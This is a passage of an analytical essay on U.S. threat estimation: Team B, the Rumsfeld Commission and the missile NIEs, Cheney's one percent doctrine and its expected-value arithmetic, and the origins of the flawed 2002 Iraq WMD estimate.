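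Estimates of Soviet warheads did become worse after Team B. Until 1977 the true number fell within the range that analysts gave, but from 1978 through 1985 it fell below that range. The timing could suggest that Team B caused the overestimates, but other things had changed as well. Soviet tests had alarmed analysts, and after the United States failed to ratify the SALT II arms control treaty, signed in 1979, they assumed that its limits would no longer restrain Soviet forces.

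CIA analysts had found the common flaw by 1982. Each forecast for a single weapon looked reasonable, but building all the weapons would have required a massive increase in Soviet spending that nobody thought likely. Team B had argued that the NIEs missed the cumulative threat by treating every program separately, but adding the programs together showed that the forecast total was too high. The analysts could not tell which programs to cut from the forecast. In 1986 the head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed a footnote to explain the problem, but the NIE was published without it.

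### Was it an overcorrection?

Team B's report comes close to meeting the conditions for an overcorrection. American analysts had seriously underestimated the Soviet missile force in the 1960s, and the advisory board cited that record to justify the exercise. The exercise also changed the rules of evidence. Its organizers asked the panel to argue only one side, and in the passage on anti-submarine warfare the panel treated missing evidence as a sign of danger. The report overstated Soviet capabilities on most points that anyone could later check.

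It is hard to show that the underestimates of the 1960s caused Team B's overestimate. The organizers picked the panel's members because they were already pessimists, so studying the earlier failures did not make them pessimistic. Some of the board members behind the exercise were also helping to found the Committee on the Present Danger, which campaigned against détente, the policy of reducing tension with Moscow. Hart would say that the missed missiles gave these people an excuse, and Moynihan would say they gave them a good reason. Both could be true of different members, or of the same ones. The attempt to correct the underestimate did produce the overestimate in a limited sense, because the missed missiles plainly made it possible for the board to persuade a president and a Director of Central Intelligence to give one school of opinion access to the government's secrets and an official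 platform.

The case that Team B caused overestimates is much weaker for the NIEs. Team B did not formally change how the agencies wrote them, their overestimates began before the panel existed, and the missile tests adequately explain the largest error about accuracy. American estimators had also considered it prudent since the early Cold War to prefer the worst plausible case, reasoning that an underestimate could bring defeat while an overestimate would only mean buying more defense than the country needed.

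An overcorrection could still have happened without Team B. Garthoff thinks the low forecasts of the 1960s made analysts and officials more worried when they then saw Soviet forces growing, and that this worry eventually led to the alarm over Minuteman. That would explain why the high forecasts appeared in 1974, before the panel met. But the Soviet force had grown very large by then, and its growth would have worried even analysts who had never underestimated it.

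## Was the 1998 Rumsfeld Commission on missile threats a second Team B?

The Rumsfeld Commission resembled Team B in some obvious ways. Members of Congress created it because they thought an official estimate was too reassuring, it reached a more alarming conclusion than the agencies had, and Paul Wolfowitz served on both panels. But two other outside groups had already reviewed the same estimate, and neither expected the threat sooner than the agencies did. Outside review therefore does not always inflate a threat, and reviewers' conclusions depend much on what they are asked.

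### The estimate that Congress rejected

In November 1995, U.S. intelligence agencies judged that over the next 15 years no country other than the declared nuclear powers would acquire a ballistic missile able to reach the 48 contiguous states or Canada. North Korea was the closest, according to the National Intelligence Council's *Emerging Missile Threats to North America During the Next 15 Years* (1995). Its Taepodong-2, then in development, might fly 4,000 to 6,000 km, enough to reach parts of Alaska and the far western Hawaiian Islands. Analysts' earliest dates for an operational missile ranged from 2000 to 2005. They thought Iran lacked the industry and money to build an ICBM in less than 15 years, and that Iraq would need at least 15 years even with substantial foreign help and no sanctions.

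The estimate appeared during a fight over missile defense. The Heritage Foundation's *Flawed Intelligence Report No Guide for Missile Threat* complained that President Bill Clinton and other opponents of a bill to deploy a national missile defense quickly used the estimate to justify their position. Some senators suspected political interference. At a hearing of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence, published as *Intelligence Analysis on the Long-Range Missile Threat to the United States* (1996), Senator Jon Kyl argued that the facts had apparently not changed since the 1993 estimates, so the method must have. Critics also thought the agencies had played down foreign assistance and the chance that a country would buy a complete missile.

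Congress's auditors raised different objections in GAO's *Foreign Missile Threats* (1996), saying that the agencies had stated their main judgment as a certainty while admitting large uncertainties elsewhere. Analysts had also relied on assumptions they did not identify as such, including that no country would sell an ICBM and that a new one would need about five years of flight tests. The auditors criticized how the agencies had argued but made no forecast of their own.

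Congress also required an independent panel, chaired by Robert Gates, a former Director of Central Intelligence. According to the CIA's *Independent Panel Review of "Emerging Missile Threats to North America"* (1996), the panel unanimously found no evidence of political interference. Its members called the estimate "politically naive" and thought it was foolish to neglect Alaska and Hawaii. They said analysts had paid too little attention to governments' motives and to missiles fired from ships, and wanted a "Red Team" to look for unexpected ways a threat could arrive before 2010.

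Yet the Gates panel thought the case against an ICBM threat before 2010 was stronger than the agencies had made it, even if countries got foreign hardware and advice. China had needed more than 20 years to develop one of its ICBMs. Any country building one would have to test it, and nearly every test program had lasted several years. The panel asked analysts to consider more possibilities but did not tell them to raise their estimate of the probability of an attack.

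### From "likely" to "could"

Dissatisfied members of Congress had meanwhile provided for another commission. Republican leaders chose six of its nine members. *Rumsfeld Reprise* (Thielmann 2003) describes this as a break with the custom of dividing seats in proportion to party strength. Thielmann, a severe critic of Rumsfeld, had run the State Department office that analyzed missile proliferation.

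The commission was more varied than Team B. Besides Wolfowitz and James Woolsey, a former Director of Central Intelligence who had criticized the 1995 NIE, it included Richard Garwin, a physicist who had long opposed missile defense, and Lee Butler, a retired general who had turned against the nuclear policy he once carried out. When they finished, the members still disagreed about how to respond to missile threats, but they were unanimous about the threat. Their agreement deserves some weight, though people can often agree that a country could build a missile even when they disagree about whether it will.

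The Rumsfeld Commission's *Report of the Commission to Assess the Ballistic Missile Threat* (1998) describes how its members departed from the usual method, in which analysts projected forward from what they knew of a program. The commissioners asked instead how close a country might be to a first flight, and whether a government intent on threatening the United States could get technology abroad and hide its progress. They looked at "inputs" such as foreign engineers, imported parts and hurried construction, which can appear before any test. They acknowledged that this meant extrapolating "beyond what the hard evidence at hand unequivocally supports."

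Their main conclusion was that North Korea and Iran would be able to inflict major destruction on the United States "within about five years of a decision to acquire such a capability." For Iraq the figure was ten years. For several of those years, the United States might not know that the country had made the decision. The Rumsfeld Commission also gave more specific timelines:

- North Korea could test the Taepodong-2 within six months of deciding to, once the missile was ready, and could deploy it rapidly if the test succeeded. Lighter versions might fly 10,000 km but would need more development.
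- Iran could demonstrate a similar missile within five years of a decision to proceed, whether or not it had already made that decision.
- Iraq could pose an ICBM threat within ten years, once the United Nations lifted its controls.

A timeline of this kind supplies only part of a forecast. The probability that Iran would have an ICBM by 2008 is roughly:

P(ICBM by 2008) = P(decision by 2003) × P(success within five years of deciding)

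Suppose Iran has an 80% chance of building an ICBM within five years of deciding to. If there is a 25% chance that it decides by 2003, the chance of an ICBM by 2008 is 20%. A reader who assumes that Iran has already decided will put it at 80%. The commissioners gave no figure for the chance of a decision, but they wrote that both North Korea and Iran placed "a high priority on threatening U.S. territory" and were already pursuing the means. As Thielmann points out, that wording suggested the five years had begun.

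### The launch and the new standards

On August 31, 1998, less than seven weeks after the commission reported, North Korea launched a three-stage Taepodong-1 over Japan to put a small satellite into orbit, but the third stage failed. American analysts had expected a test, but they did not know until the launch that the rocket had a third stage, with which it could potentially carry a very small payload to intercontinental range.

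The launch seemed to vindicate the commission, and it did expose a failure of imagination about the rocket's design. But the agencies had not been consistently late in their predictions. They reviewed their own 1994 forecasts in the National Intelligence Council's *Foreign Missile Developments and the Ballistic Missile Threat to the United States* (1999). They had expected tests of both Taepodong missiles years too early and had been about right on when North Korea would show the potential for intercontinental range, though they had underestimated the Taepodong-1.

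The 1999 NIE defined a threat differently from its predecessor. Analysts now described what countries could build as well as what they were likely to build. They considered all 50 states instead of the contiguous 48, and they dated a threat from the first flight test instead of from deployment. They also looked ahead to 2015, five years further than before.

In *Assessing the Assessment*, Cirincione (2000) attributed almost all the difference between the 1999 NIE and earlier ones to the first three changes. Adding the western tip of Alaska reduced the range a missile needed by about 5,000 km, and counting a threat from a missile's first test moved its projected date up by about five years. He concluded that the agencies had lowered their standards while foreign programs had advanced only incrementally.

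Some of the changes are easier to defend than others. Leaving out two states had been a mistake, as the Gates panel said. Robert Walpole, who oversaw the 1999 NIE, denied that it depended on remote islands. He said at the hearing published as the Senate Governmental Affairs Committee's *Ballistic Missile Threats to the United States* (2000) that the classified version showed which missiles could reach cities such as Atlanta and Miami. Counting from the first test made sense if a country would rely on a missile it had flown only once, and the agencies openly stated that this produced earlier dates.

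The 1999 estimate gave much more prominence than the 1995 NIE to what countries could do, even if they were unlikely to do it. Walpole told the senators that the 1995 NIE had considered only what was likely and the commission only what was possible, and that he wanted to consider both. That was unfair to the 1995 analysts, who had written that North Korea might have an ICBM with a range of 8,000 to 10,000 km as early as 2010 if its program was faster and more aggressive than they thought likely. In 1999, most analysts believed that Iraq could test an ICBM with a light payload within a few years, although they thought it unlikely. The commission's figure for Iraq had been ten years, so on this point the official estimate was more alarming than the commission's report.

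Some analysts objected in the NIE that the prominence given to missiles countries "could" develop gave "more credence than is warranted" to developments that might prove implausible. The State Department's intelligence bureau dissented publicly in February 2001, telling the Senate that only North Korea could threaten the American homeland with new long-range missiles that decade, and only if it resumed the tests it had suspended in 1999.

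### The forecasts after 28 years

| Country | 1995 NIE | Rumsfeld Commission, 1998 | 1999 NIE | Outcome by 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North Korea | No missile able to reach the 48 states by 2010 | ICBM about five years after a decision | Taepodong-2 test probably in 1999; ICBM threat "most likely" by 2015 | Taepodong-2 failed in 2006; satellite in orbit in 2012; first ICBM tests in 2017 |
| Iran | No ICBM in less than 15 years | ICBM test possible within five years of a decision | ICBM threat "probably" by 2015 | Satellite in orbit in 2009; no confirmed ICBM test |
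| Iraq | At least 15 years, even with help | Ten years, once controls ended | ICBM threat "possibly" by 2015 | No ICBM; the U.S.-led invasion of 2003 ended the program |

The 1995 NIE's main judgment was correct. North Korea did not test a missile with the range to reach the contiguous United States until 2017, seven years after the forecast period ended. The auditors were still right that the agencies had expressed too much certainty. The analysts had also been too pessimistic about the Taepodong-2, which was not operational by 2005 and failed less than a minute into its first flight in 2006.

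The 1999 NIE did worse on Iran. Analysts' views of when Iran would test an ICBM ranged from "likely before 2010" to less than an even chance by 2015, but the summary said the United States would "probably" face an Iranian ICBM threat by 2015, which it did not. Iran launched a satellite before 2010, as analysts had expected, but the rocket was much too small to become the ICBM they had described.

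The 1999 NIE's forecast for North Korea was off by two years if the threat began with the first ICBM test. It was right if the rocket that put a satellite in orbit in 2012 counts, as the agencies' broad definition arguably allows. The prediction that North Korea would test a Taepodong-2 in 1999 was off by seven years, though analysts had added "unless delayed for political reasons," and North Korea did suspend its tests that September. Cirincione had complained that the agencies did not consider significant political changes in their projections, and in this case diplomacy affected the date more than engineering did.

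The commission is harder to score. If analysts write that a country could test an ICBM within five years and no test follows, only evidence from inside the program could show they were wrong, because the country may have been able to test one and chosen not to. A forecast that a country probably will test an ICBM can fail, and readers can check how often such forecasts come true.

In the commission's case, the date of the decision is also unknown. North Korea first flew an ICBM 19 years after the commission's report, but only five and a half years after Kim Jong Un took power in December 2011. Either date could be the start of the five years. Thielmann allowed for this uncertainty on the report's fifth anniversary, when he wrote that the commission had been wrong about the countries' intentions, how fast they could move, or both.

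### The argument that the commission was right

The commission's defenders have evidence beyond the 1998 launch. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing the Intelligence Community's Report on the Missile Threat* listed faults in the 1995 NIE that the commission tried to correct, including neglect of the link between satellite launchers and missiles. North Korea developed its long-range rocketry partly through satellite launches. It also declared its nuclear force complete in November 2017, after flying its first ICBM twice and a larger model once. The commission had predicted that new missile powers would not run long American-style test series, and it was closer to the truth on this than the Gates panel.

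Another defense is that a missile shield takes many years to build, so a government needs to know the earliest date it might need one. Senator Fred Thompson made a similar argument when he told Walpole that Congress absolutely needed an assessment of what could happen. This is a good reason to ask for the earliest plausible date, but not to treat it as the likely one.

### How far the case fits an overcorrection

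An overcorrection requires an earlier miss, and there was none on ICBMs. Members of Congress rejected a forecast for 2010 that turned out to be right. But the commissioners did find failures on shorter-range missiles. They judged that North Korea had deployed the Nodong, which could reach Japan, long before the U.S. government recognized it, and they reported that assessments of some important programs had lagged by two to eight years. They cited these failures as reasons for their method, so their work meets the second condition, that the earlier miss motivated the new approach. It is less clear that these failures motivated the politicians who created the commission.

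The commission also changed the rules of evidence, as the third condition requires, but its reasoning was better than Team B's inference from the absence of a Soviet weapon. The commissioners argued that because the agencies had discovered known programs late, other activity was probably going undetected. That inference is reasonable because it rests on what analysts had found, but it does not show which country is hiding an ICBM program or how close that country is to having a missile.

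The 1999 NIE partly meets the fourth condition. Its forecast for Iran was too high. The analysts knew they had already predicted North Korean tests too early, so they had less excuse for expecting quick progress from countries with weaker programs. Most of the other alarming statements were about what "could" happen, and those inflated the threat only if readers took them as predictions.

It is less certain that the remedy caused the error. The agencies wrote that they had taken the commission's recommendations into account, but Walpole also said that they changed their method because the third stage had surprised them. That surprise was new evidence that justified more concern about North Korea and potential buyers of its rockets. It does not explain why analysts gave so much space to an Iraqi ICBM that most of them did not expect. The commission's influence and pressure from Congress, which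 had attacked the agencies for complacency for three years, are more likely explanations.

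## What did the one percent doctrine change after 9/11?

On September 11, 2001, U.S. officials missed a real threat, and 19 members of Osama bin Laden's terrorist organization, al-Qaeda, killed about 3,000 people with hijacked airliners. By the end of November, Vice President Dick Cheney had given CIA officers a rule for responding to a small chance that al-Qaeda was getting a nuclear weapon. The 9/11 Commission, which investigated the attacks, did not report until July 2004, so its finding of a failure of imagination cannot have inspired Cheney's rule. The Commission wanted officials to imagine more kinds of attack and then look for evidence of them, whereas Cheney, as quoted by the journalist Ron Suskind, wanted a response that did not depend on the evidence.

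### Making imagination routine

Several officials had imagined terrorists using aircraft as weapons before 2001, according to "Foresight—and Hindsight," a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's report. In 1998 Richard Clarke, who coordinated counterterrorism at the White House, ran an exercise in which terrorists loaded a Learjet with explosives and flew it toward Washington. Participants found no clear way to stop it. A year later, Federal Aviation Administration analysts listed a suicide hijacking among the things bin Laden might try, but thought it unlikely because it would give hijackers no chance to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military planners considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped the idea, partly because it seemed too unrealistic.

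Nobody turned these ideas into instructions for the people who collected intelligence or protected aircraft. The Commission therefore wanted a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination." It identified four steps in the methods analysts had developed since Pearl Harbor to prevent surprise attacks, and found that the government had skipped all four for hijacked aircraft.

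| Step | What happened before 9/11 |
|---|---|
| Think about how an enemy might launch a surprise attack | The CIA's Counterterrorist Center did not analyze how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon |
| Identify telltale signs of the most dangerous possibilities | The center listed none, such as suspects learning to fly large jets |
| Collect intelligence on those signs where feasible | Nobody set a requirement to look for them, and the arrest of a suspicious flight student in August 2001 had no effect on warning |
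| Adopt defenses, or at least arrange for an earlier warning | Neither intelligence agencies nor aviation experts analyzed defenses against aircraft under terrorist control |

Only the first step adds possibilities. The second and third produce evidence, which can lower a probability as well as raise it. The Commission believed that a "red team", analysts who think through an attack from the enemy's side, would soon have noticed al-Qaeda's main difficulty, that it had never had a suicide operative able to fly a large jet. Analysts could then have watched flight schools, and finding no suspects there would have given them some reason to worry less.

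The fourth step calls for acting before anyone knows whether an attack is likely. But the defenses the Commission had in mind, such as stronger cockpit doors and longer no-fly lists, cost little compared with a war. None of the four steps requires analysts to call an attack more probable than their evidence suggests.

The Commission found an important exception to this neglect in analysts' use of these methods to study al-Qaeda's efforts to get chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Cheney's rule therefore dealt with the kind of al-Qaeda attack that the CIA had already studied most methodically.

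### Posner's objection

Richard Posner, a federal appeals judge and legal theorist, criticized the 9/11 Commission's report in the *New York Times Book Review* in 2004. In a passage quoted in Memex's *Richard Posner on the 9/11 Commission Report*, he called the story of how the attacks surprised the government "a product of hindsight; it could not be otherwise." He argued that once people know how the attackers succeeded, they can easily find missed opportunities to stop them. This tempts them to blame the intelligence system, when the real causes may have been bad luck, the enemy's skill or the difficulty of protecting an almost infinite number of targets.

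An experiment by the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff, described in the Washington Examiner's *The 9/11 Commission Looks Backward*, supports the first part of this argument. Fischhoff gave five groups the same short history of a war between British forces and the Gurkhas. He told four of the groups how the war had ended, each with a different ending, and told the fifth nothing. When he asked how likely each ending had been during the fighting, people gave a higher probability to whichever ending he had told them was true.

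The Commission opened its chapter by warning of this danger. Clarke admitted that his advice would not have prevented the attacks even if the government had followed it immediately, and the Commission itself doubted that putting two of the hijackers on a watchlist would have been enough. Richard Falkenrath, a former White House official, complained in a review essay in *International Security* that the report's discussion of the government's failures did not explain how different policies could have stopped the attacks.

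Clarke also told the Commission that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens or hundreds of thousands of warnings. A red team in 1999 would not have known to start with airliners and would have had to work through many other equally plausible schemes. Still, checking whether an agency applied its own methods to a threat does not require knowing how events turned out. Posner's objection is therefore a good reason not to expect the four steps to prevent the next surprise, but less of a reason to skip them.

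*Reading Richard Posner's Preventing Surprise Attacks* (Anderson, 2005) summarizes Posner's book, in which he concluded that governments have probably already reached the limits of what they can do to prevent such attacks, and that reforms may solve some problems while making others worse. If he was right, a government that resolves never to be surprised again cannot meet that standard.

### What Cheney said

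In the fall of 2001, a Western intelligence service told the CIA that two Pakistani nuclear experts had met bin Laden and his deputy, Ayman al-Zawahiri, in Afghanistan that August and discussed how al-Qaeda might build a nuclear device. One of the experts, Sultan Bashiruddin Mahmood, had once directed nuclear power at Pakistan's Atomic Energy Commission. He had also founded Umma Tameer-e-Nau (UTN), which presented itself as a charity. Libya's intelligence chief told a CIA officer that UTN had tried to sell his country a nuclear weapon.

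George Tenet, the Director of Central Intelligence, took this information to the White House in late November. The best-known account of the meeting comes from Suskind's 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*. In a PBS NewsHour segment of the same name, Suskind read out the passage in which Cheney considers whether Pakistani scientists might be helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear bomb. If the chance is even one percent, Cheney says, "we have to treat it as a certainty, in terms of our response." He adds, "It's not about our analysis or finding a preponderance of evidence."

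Tenet gave a different version in his memoir, *At the Center of the Storm* (2007). Cheney asked whether al-Qaeda had a nuclear weapon, and a CIA analyst replied that by a traditional assessment it probably did not, "but I can't assure you they don't." Cheney then said that if there was a one percent chance, "you have to pursue it as if it were true."

In Tenet's version, the one percent is the chance that al-Qaeda already has a weapon, while in Suskind's it is the chance that Pakistani scientists are helping al-Qaeda get one, which was surely well above one percent after the campfire meeting. Investigators can "pursue" a lead as if it were true, as in Tenet's version, by following it until it proves false, but treating a threat as a certainty "in terms of our response," as in Suskind's, could justify a war.

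Tenet was at the briefing, and he thinks people have misinterpreted Cheney's remark. He is convinced that Cheney did not mean officials should ignore contrary evidence or apply the rule to every threat to national security. But Tenet defends the remark and shared the attitude behind it, so he is not a neutral witness. Suskind's sources are hard to judge, and a Christian Science Monitor reviewer complained in *Has life in America gotten any safer since 9/11?* that readers cannot tell how he knows what he knows. Even so, Tenet's memoir confirms that Cheney made the remark at that briefing and named the one percent figure.

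In an October 2006 interview with Time, Cheney said that the ultimate threat was now 19 men in an American city with a nuclear weapon, rather than 19 men with airliners, and that 9/11 had made this clear (American Presidency Project, *Interview of the Vice President by Time Magazine*, 2006). The interviewers did not ask him about the one percent remark.

The immediate response was fairly restrained. President George W. Bush sent Tenet to Pakistan the next day, and Tenet persuaded President Pervez Musharraf to investigate UTN more seriously. With American experts present, Mahmood confirmed the meeting and produced a rough bomb design that he had shared with al-Qaeda. He said he had told bin Laden that the hardest part was getting the nuclear material, and that bin Laden had replied, "What if we already have the material?" Mahmood did not know whether the question was hypothetical. Tenet concluded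 that the CIA appeared to have disrupted UTN's dealings with al-Qaeda at an early stage. A government that weighted a threat's harm by its probability, as is usual, would also have sent Tenet to Pakistan, because the lead was good and the trip took little effort.

### The arithmetic

Cheney's rule, as Suskind reports it, can justify an expensive response that would not be worthwhile if officials weighed the attack by its probability. Suppose a nuclear attack would cause a loss of $1 trillion, and a $50 billion response would be certain to prevent it. If the attack has a 1% chance of happening, the expected benefit of the response is $10 billion, a fifth of its cost. The response becomes worthwhile only when the chance of an attack exceeds 5%. But if officials treat the attack as certain, the expected benefit rises to $1 trillion, twenty times the cost.

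The waste grows as leads accumulate. If officials have 100 independent leads, each with a 1% chance of being real, they should expect one to be real, but there is a 37% chance (0.99^100) that none are. Spending $50 billion on every lead would cost $5 trillion and prevent an expected loss of $1 trillion. If many of the leads come from the same detainee or rumor, they are not independent, and the chance that all are false is higher.

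Under the rule, officials also have little use for better intelligence. If analysts find that one lead has a 2% chance of being real and another has 40%, the rule still requires the same response to both. The philosopher Jeremy Waldron made a similar complaint in the London Review of Books in 2008, comparing officials who follow the doctrine to someone who sees threats everywhere and has no way of deciding which matter most.

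Probably no one applied the one percent figure literally. If a search that would find a real weapon 40% of the time finds nothing, a 1% chance falls to 0.6%, and officials who followed the rule exactly would stop treating the threat as certain. Tenet set a stricter standard, writing that the government had to "rule out any possibility" of terrorists succeeding in their quest for such weapons. That standard has no threshold and reverses the burden of proof, because it requires action until someone shows there is no danger.

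Waldron was reviewing *Worst-Case Scenarios* (2007) by the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who treats the doctrine as one of several precautionary principles. These are rules for making decisions by focusing on the worst outcome instead of weighing every outcome by its probability. Sunstein's main objection, as Waldron explains it, is that the doctrine gives too little weight to the possible drawbacks of a response. A response can also create what Sunstein calls "substitute risks". For example, if regulators delay a new drug to rule out a rare side effect, patients may die of the disease in the meantime.

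Acting against one small chance of catastrophe can create another. If pressing Musharraf to arrest respected scientists had a 1% chance of bringing down his government and leaving Pakistan's nuclear weapons to extremists, an official who treated every such chance as certain would have to both press him and leave him alone. To choose, the official would have to compare how likely and how harmful the two outcomes were.

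Waldron also applied the doctrine to torture. Many people who oppose torture make an exception for a "ticking bomb" case, in which a prisoner knows where a nuclear device is and the authorities can reach it in time if he talks. If there is a one in four chance each that the device exists, that the prisoner knows where it is, and that the authorities can reach it in time, the chance of all three is about 1.6%. Under Cheney's rule, that would be enough to treat the case as certain and torture the prisoner.

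### The best defense

It can still be sensible to spend a lot of money on an unlikely danger. The mathematician John Allen Paulos, who criticized the doctrine in *Who's Counting* (2006), pointed out that doctors routinely vaccinate people against diseases they have much less than a 1% chance of catching. Tenet thought conventional risk assessment no longer applied to terrorists with nuclear weapons because a nuclear attack would "change history". If a government values the harm from an attack, including the deaths and political consequences, at $10 trillion, a 1% chance of it justifies spending $100 billion, twice the cost of the response in the example.

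This defense makes a good case for multiplying a small probability by a very large harm, but not for ignoring the probability. If the chance were 0.01% instead of 1%, the same calculation would justify spending only $1 billion. Officials would therefore need a rough estimate of the chance, which is hard to make for an event that has never happened. Paulos worried that somebody could mistake a huge number of threats for one percent chances, and that military action against them would be irrevocable.

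The case for spending money to investigate a threat is even stronger. In the original example, with a loss of $1 trillion, the cheapest choice without further information is to do nothing and accept an expected loss of $10 billion. If an investigation could show in time whether the threat was real, the government would spend $50 billion only if it was, which is one case in a hundred, or $0.5 billion on average. The investigation is therefore worth up to $9.5 billion. This supports "pursuing" a one percent chance, as Tenet remembers Cheney putting it. When officials have no time to investigate, they are back to weighing the probability, the harm and the cost.

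In *Terror, Security, and Money* (2011), political scientist John Mueller and engineer Mark Stewart calculated how many attacks the increase in U.S. homeland security spending since 2001 would have to prevent to be worth its cost. For attacks on the scale of the failed Times Square car bombing of 2010, the break-even number was 1,667 a year, or more than four a day. Preventing a much smaller number of nuclear attacks would justify the same spending, so their result does not settle how much to spend on preventing one. But under their method, anyone who defends the spending has to say how many attacks it prevents, which officials who treat unlikely attacks as certain never have to do.

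### Threat reports after 9/11

Suskind told The American Prospect that the doctrine guided U.S. policy for years and made "mere suspicion" the standard for using American power. The handling of threat reports fits this description well. In late 2001, foreign intelligence services passed on unsubstantiated rumors that terrorists had smuggled a small nuclear device into the United States and were taking it to New York. Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi, an al-Qaeda trainer in Egyptian custody, added a story about canisters of nuclear material but later recanted it. The Department of Energy quietly sent radiation detectors to the city.

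The government responded to other threats more publicly. The Week's *The One Percent Doctrine* describes Suskind's account of national alerts about malls, banks and supermarkets, which followed the rough interrogation of a detainee Suskind considered mentally disturbed. Waldron retells another episode from Suskind's book, in which officials suspected that al-Qaeda was hiding target coordinates in digital images. At various times in 2003, soldiers filled Grand Central Station in New York and the public threat level rose, but the hidden messages turned out to be imaginary.

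The radiation detectors are easy to defend, because they cost little and might have shown whether the rumors were true. The public alerts and the soldiers are harder to justify. They may have deterred someone, but they did little to help officials tell real threats from false ones. Officials inflated the threat if they told the public that an attack was coming when they had only a doubtful report, but not if they called the report unconfirmed and took precautions anyway.

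It is less clear that Cheney's rule caused any of this. In the 2006 interview, he recalled that a month after 9/11 nobody would have thought it likely that the country would go five years without another attack. Officials who think an attack is likely don't need a rule for one percent chances. Cheney also credited surveillance, detention and other government measures with preventing further attacks. They may have done so, but five years without an attack would also be expected if al-Qaeda had been less able to strike the United States than officials feared.

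Tenet's account of Pakistan suggests that the government did not apply the rule consistently. The CIA knew that A. Q. Khan, the leading figure in Pakistan's nuclear program, ran a network that was supplying Libya, but when Tenet met Musharraf about UTN, he chose not to mention Khan. British and American officers kept watching the network, and in October 2003 they had a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya diverted to Italy. Khan publicly admitted responsibility in February 2004. If officials had treated every one percent chance of terrorists getting a nuclear weapon as a certainty, they would hardly have let a known seller of nuclear technology stay in business for two more years. They apparently judged that waiting would bring better evidence and a better result.

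### The case for war in Iraq

Suskind's most serious claim, as WBUR (2006) summarizes it, is that the doctrine guided the policies that led to war in Iraq. Waldron explains that some officials who sincerely believed Iraq might have weapons of mass destruction could have put the chance at one in three or one in five. Under the doctrine, that was more than enough to act on, and they did not need to wait for better evidence or consider the consequences of a war. Waldron lists some of those consequences, including the deaths of tens or hundreds of thousands of Iraqis and an occupation that left the United States unable to use force elsewhere.

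But the administration did not tell the public that it was going to war over a small chance. In recordings broadcast by Michigan Public (2007), Bush says, "Facing clear evidence of peril, we cannot wait for the final proof." The second half resembles Cheney's rule, but in the first half Bush claims that the evidence is already clear. Cheney says he believes Iraq has "in fact, reconstituted nuclear weapons." Tenet, interviewed on the same program, said the intelligence agencies had believed Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear program but would not have a weapon until 2007 or 2009. That judgment was itself wrong, but it was much less alarming than Cheney's claim.

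In Suskind's version, the doctrine governs how officials respond to a threat, not how they estimate its likelihood, so an official could follow it and still say honestly that a threat was unlikely. But it is hard to persuade a country to fight a war over a one percent chance, so leaders who have decided to act on weak evidence have a strong reason to overstate it. If the doctrine led to threat inflation over Iraq, this is probably how, though Bush and Cheney's public statements alone cannot show whether they were hiding doubts or had none.

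Administration officials may also have had other reasons for the war. Common Dreams' *After Thousands Have Died Tenet Comes Clean* (2007) quotes Tenet as writing that he doubted weapons of mass destruction were its principal cause. According to The Nation's *George Tenet's Evasions*, he also wrote that the administration never seriously considered any option other than full-scale war. Tenet had led the CIA when it made its mistakes about Iraq, so he had an interest in blaming the White House. But if he was right, the one percent doctrine helped officials justify the invasion more than it led them to decide on it.

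## How did the 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons come to be wrong?

In October 2002, U.S. intelligence agencies judged in a 90-page National Intelligence Estimate (NIE), *Iraq's Continuing Programs for Weapons of Mass Destruction*, that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program. Members of the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence had asked for the estimate during the debate about military action, according to the committee's account in *The Rapid Production of the October 2002 National Intelligence Estimate*. The agencies had never written an NIE devoted to these programs, and they finished this one in about three weeks instead of the usual several months.

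After the March 2003 invasion, the Iraq Survey Group searched for the weapons. Charles Duelfer, who later led the search, writes in *Finding the Truth* that it ran from May 2003 to September 2004. President Bush also appointed a commission, led by former senator Charles Robb and federal appeals judge Laurence Silberman, to explain what had gone wrong. The table compares the NIE with the Iraq Survey Group's findings, as reported in the commission's *Case Study: Iraq* (2005).

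| Subject | Judgment in October 2002 | Dissent | What the Iraq Survey Group found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | Iraq was rebuilding its program and would probably have a weapon by 2007 to 2009 (moderate confidence) | State Department: evidence inadequate. Energy Department: rebuilding, but the aluminum tubes were probably not part of it | No attempt to rebuild after 1991, and a steadily decaying ability to do so |
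| Biological | Iraq had biological weapons (high confidence), mobile laboratories and a program larger than before the 1991 Gulf War | None | Iraq destroyed its weapons in 1991 and 1992; no mobile laboratories |
| Chemical | Iraq had chemical weapons (high confidence), had resumed production and probably held 100 to 500 metric tons | None | Iraq destroyed its hidden stockpile in 1991; no credible sign of later production |
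| Drones | Probably for delivering biological agents; could threaten the United States if brought close | Air Force: mainly for reconnaissance | For reconnaissance and electronic warfare |
| Missiles | Some exceeded the UN limit of 150 km (high confidence); perhaps a few dozen hidden Scuds | None | Some did exceed the limit; no Scuds after 1991 |

Duelfer told senators that he could not rule out hidden weapons left over from before 1991 but thought it unlikely that any remained, RFE/RL reported. His team found dozens of chemical munitions, all made before the Gulf War.

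Iraq's own conduct helped make it look guilty. Saddam Hussein, its ruler, first tried to hide many of his weapons from UN inspectors and then, in July 1991, had them secretly destroyed without keeping proper records. He wanted the UN to lift its economic sanctions, but he also wanted Iran to go on fearing him, so he never fully cooperated with the inspectors. Probably only six or seven senior officials knew what he had decided. When he told his generals in December 2002 that Iraq had no such weapons, they were surprised, and some still did not believe it. The Iraq Survey Group also concluded that he wanted to recreate his arsenal once sanctions ended, so the agencies were more accurate about his intentions than about the weapons he had.

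### The aluminum tubes

At the end of 2000, analysts believed Iraq wanted to rebuild its nuclear program but had no firm evidence that it had started. In March 2001 they learned that Iraq was trying to buy high-strength aluminum alloy tubes, and they obtained samples from a shipment seized overseas. The CIA thought the tubes were most likely rotors for gas centrifuges, machines that spin uranium gas at high speed to concentrate the form of uranium needed for a bomb.

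Analysts at the Department of Energy, the government's main source of nuclear expertise, disagreed. They thought the tubes could serve as centrifuge rotors but were poorly suited to it, and that Iraq more likely wanted them for the Nasser 81, an 81-millimeter artillery rocket. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which had inspected Iraq's nuclear sites, agreed.

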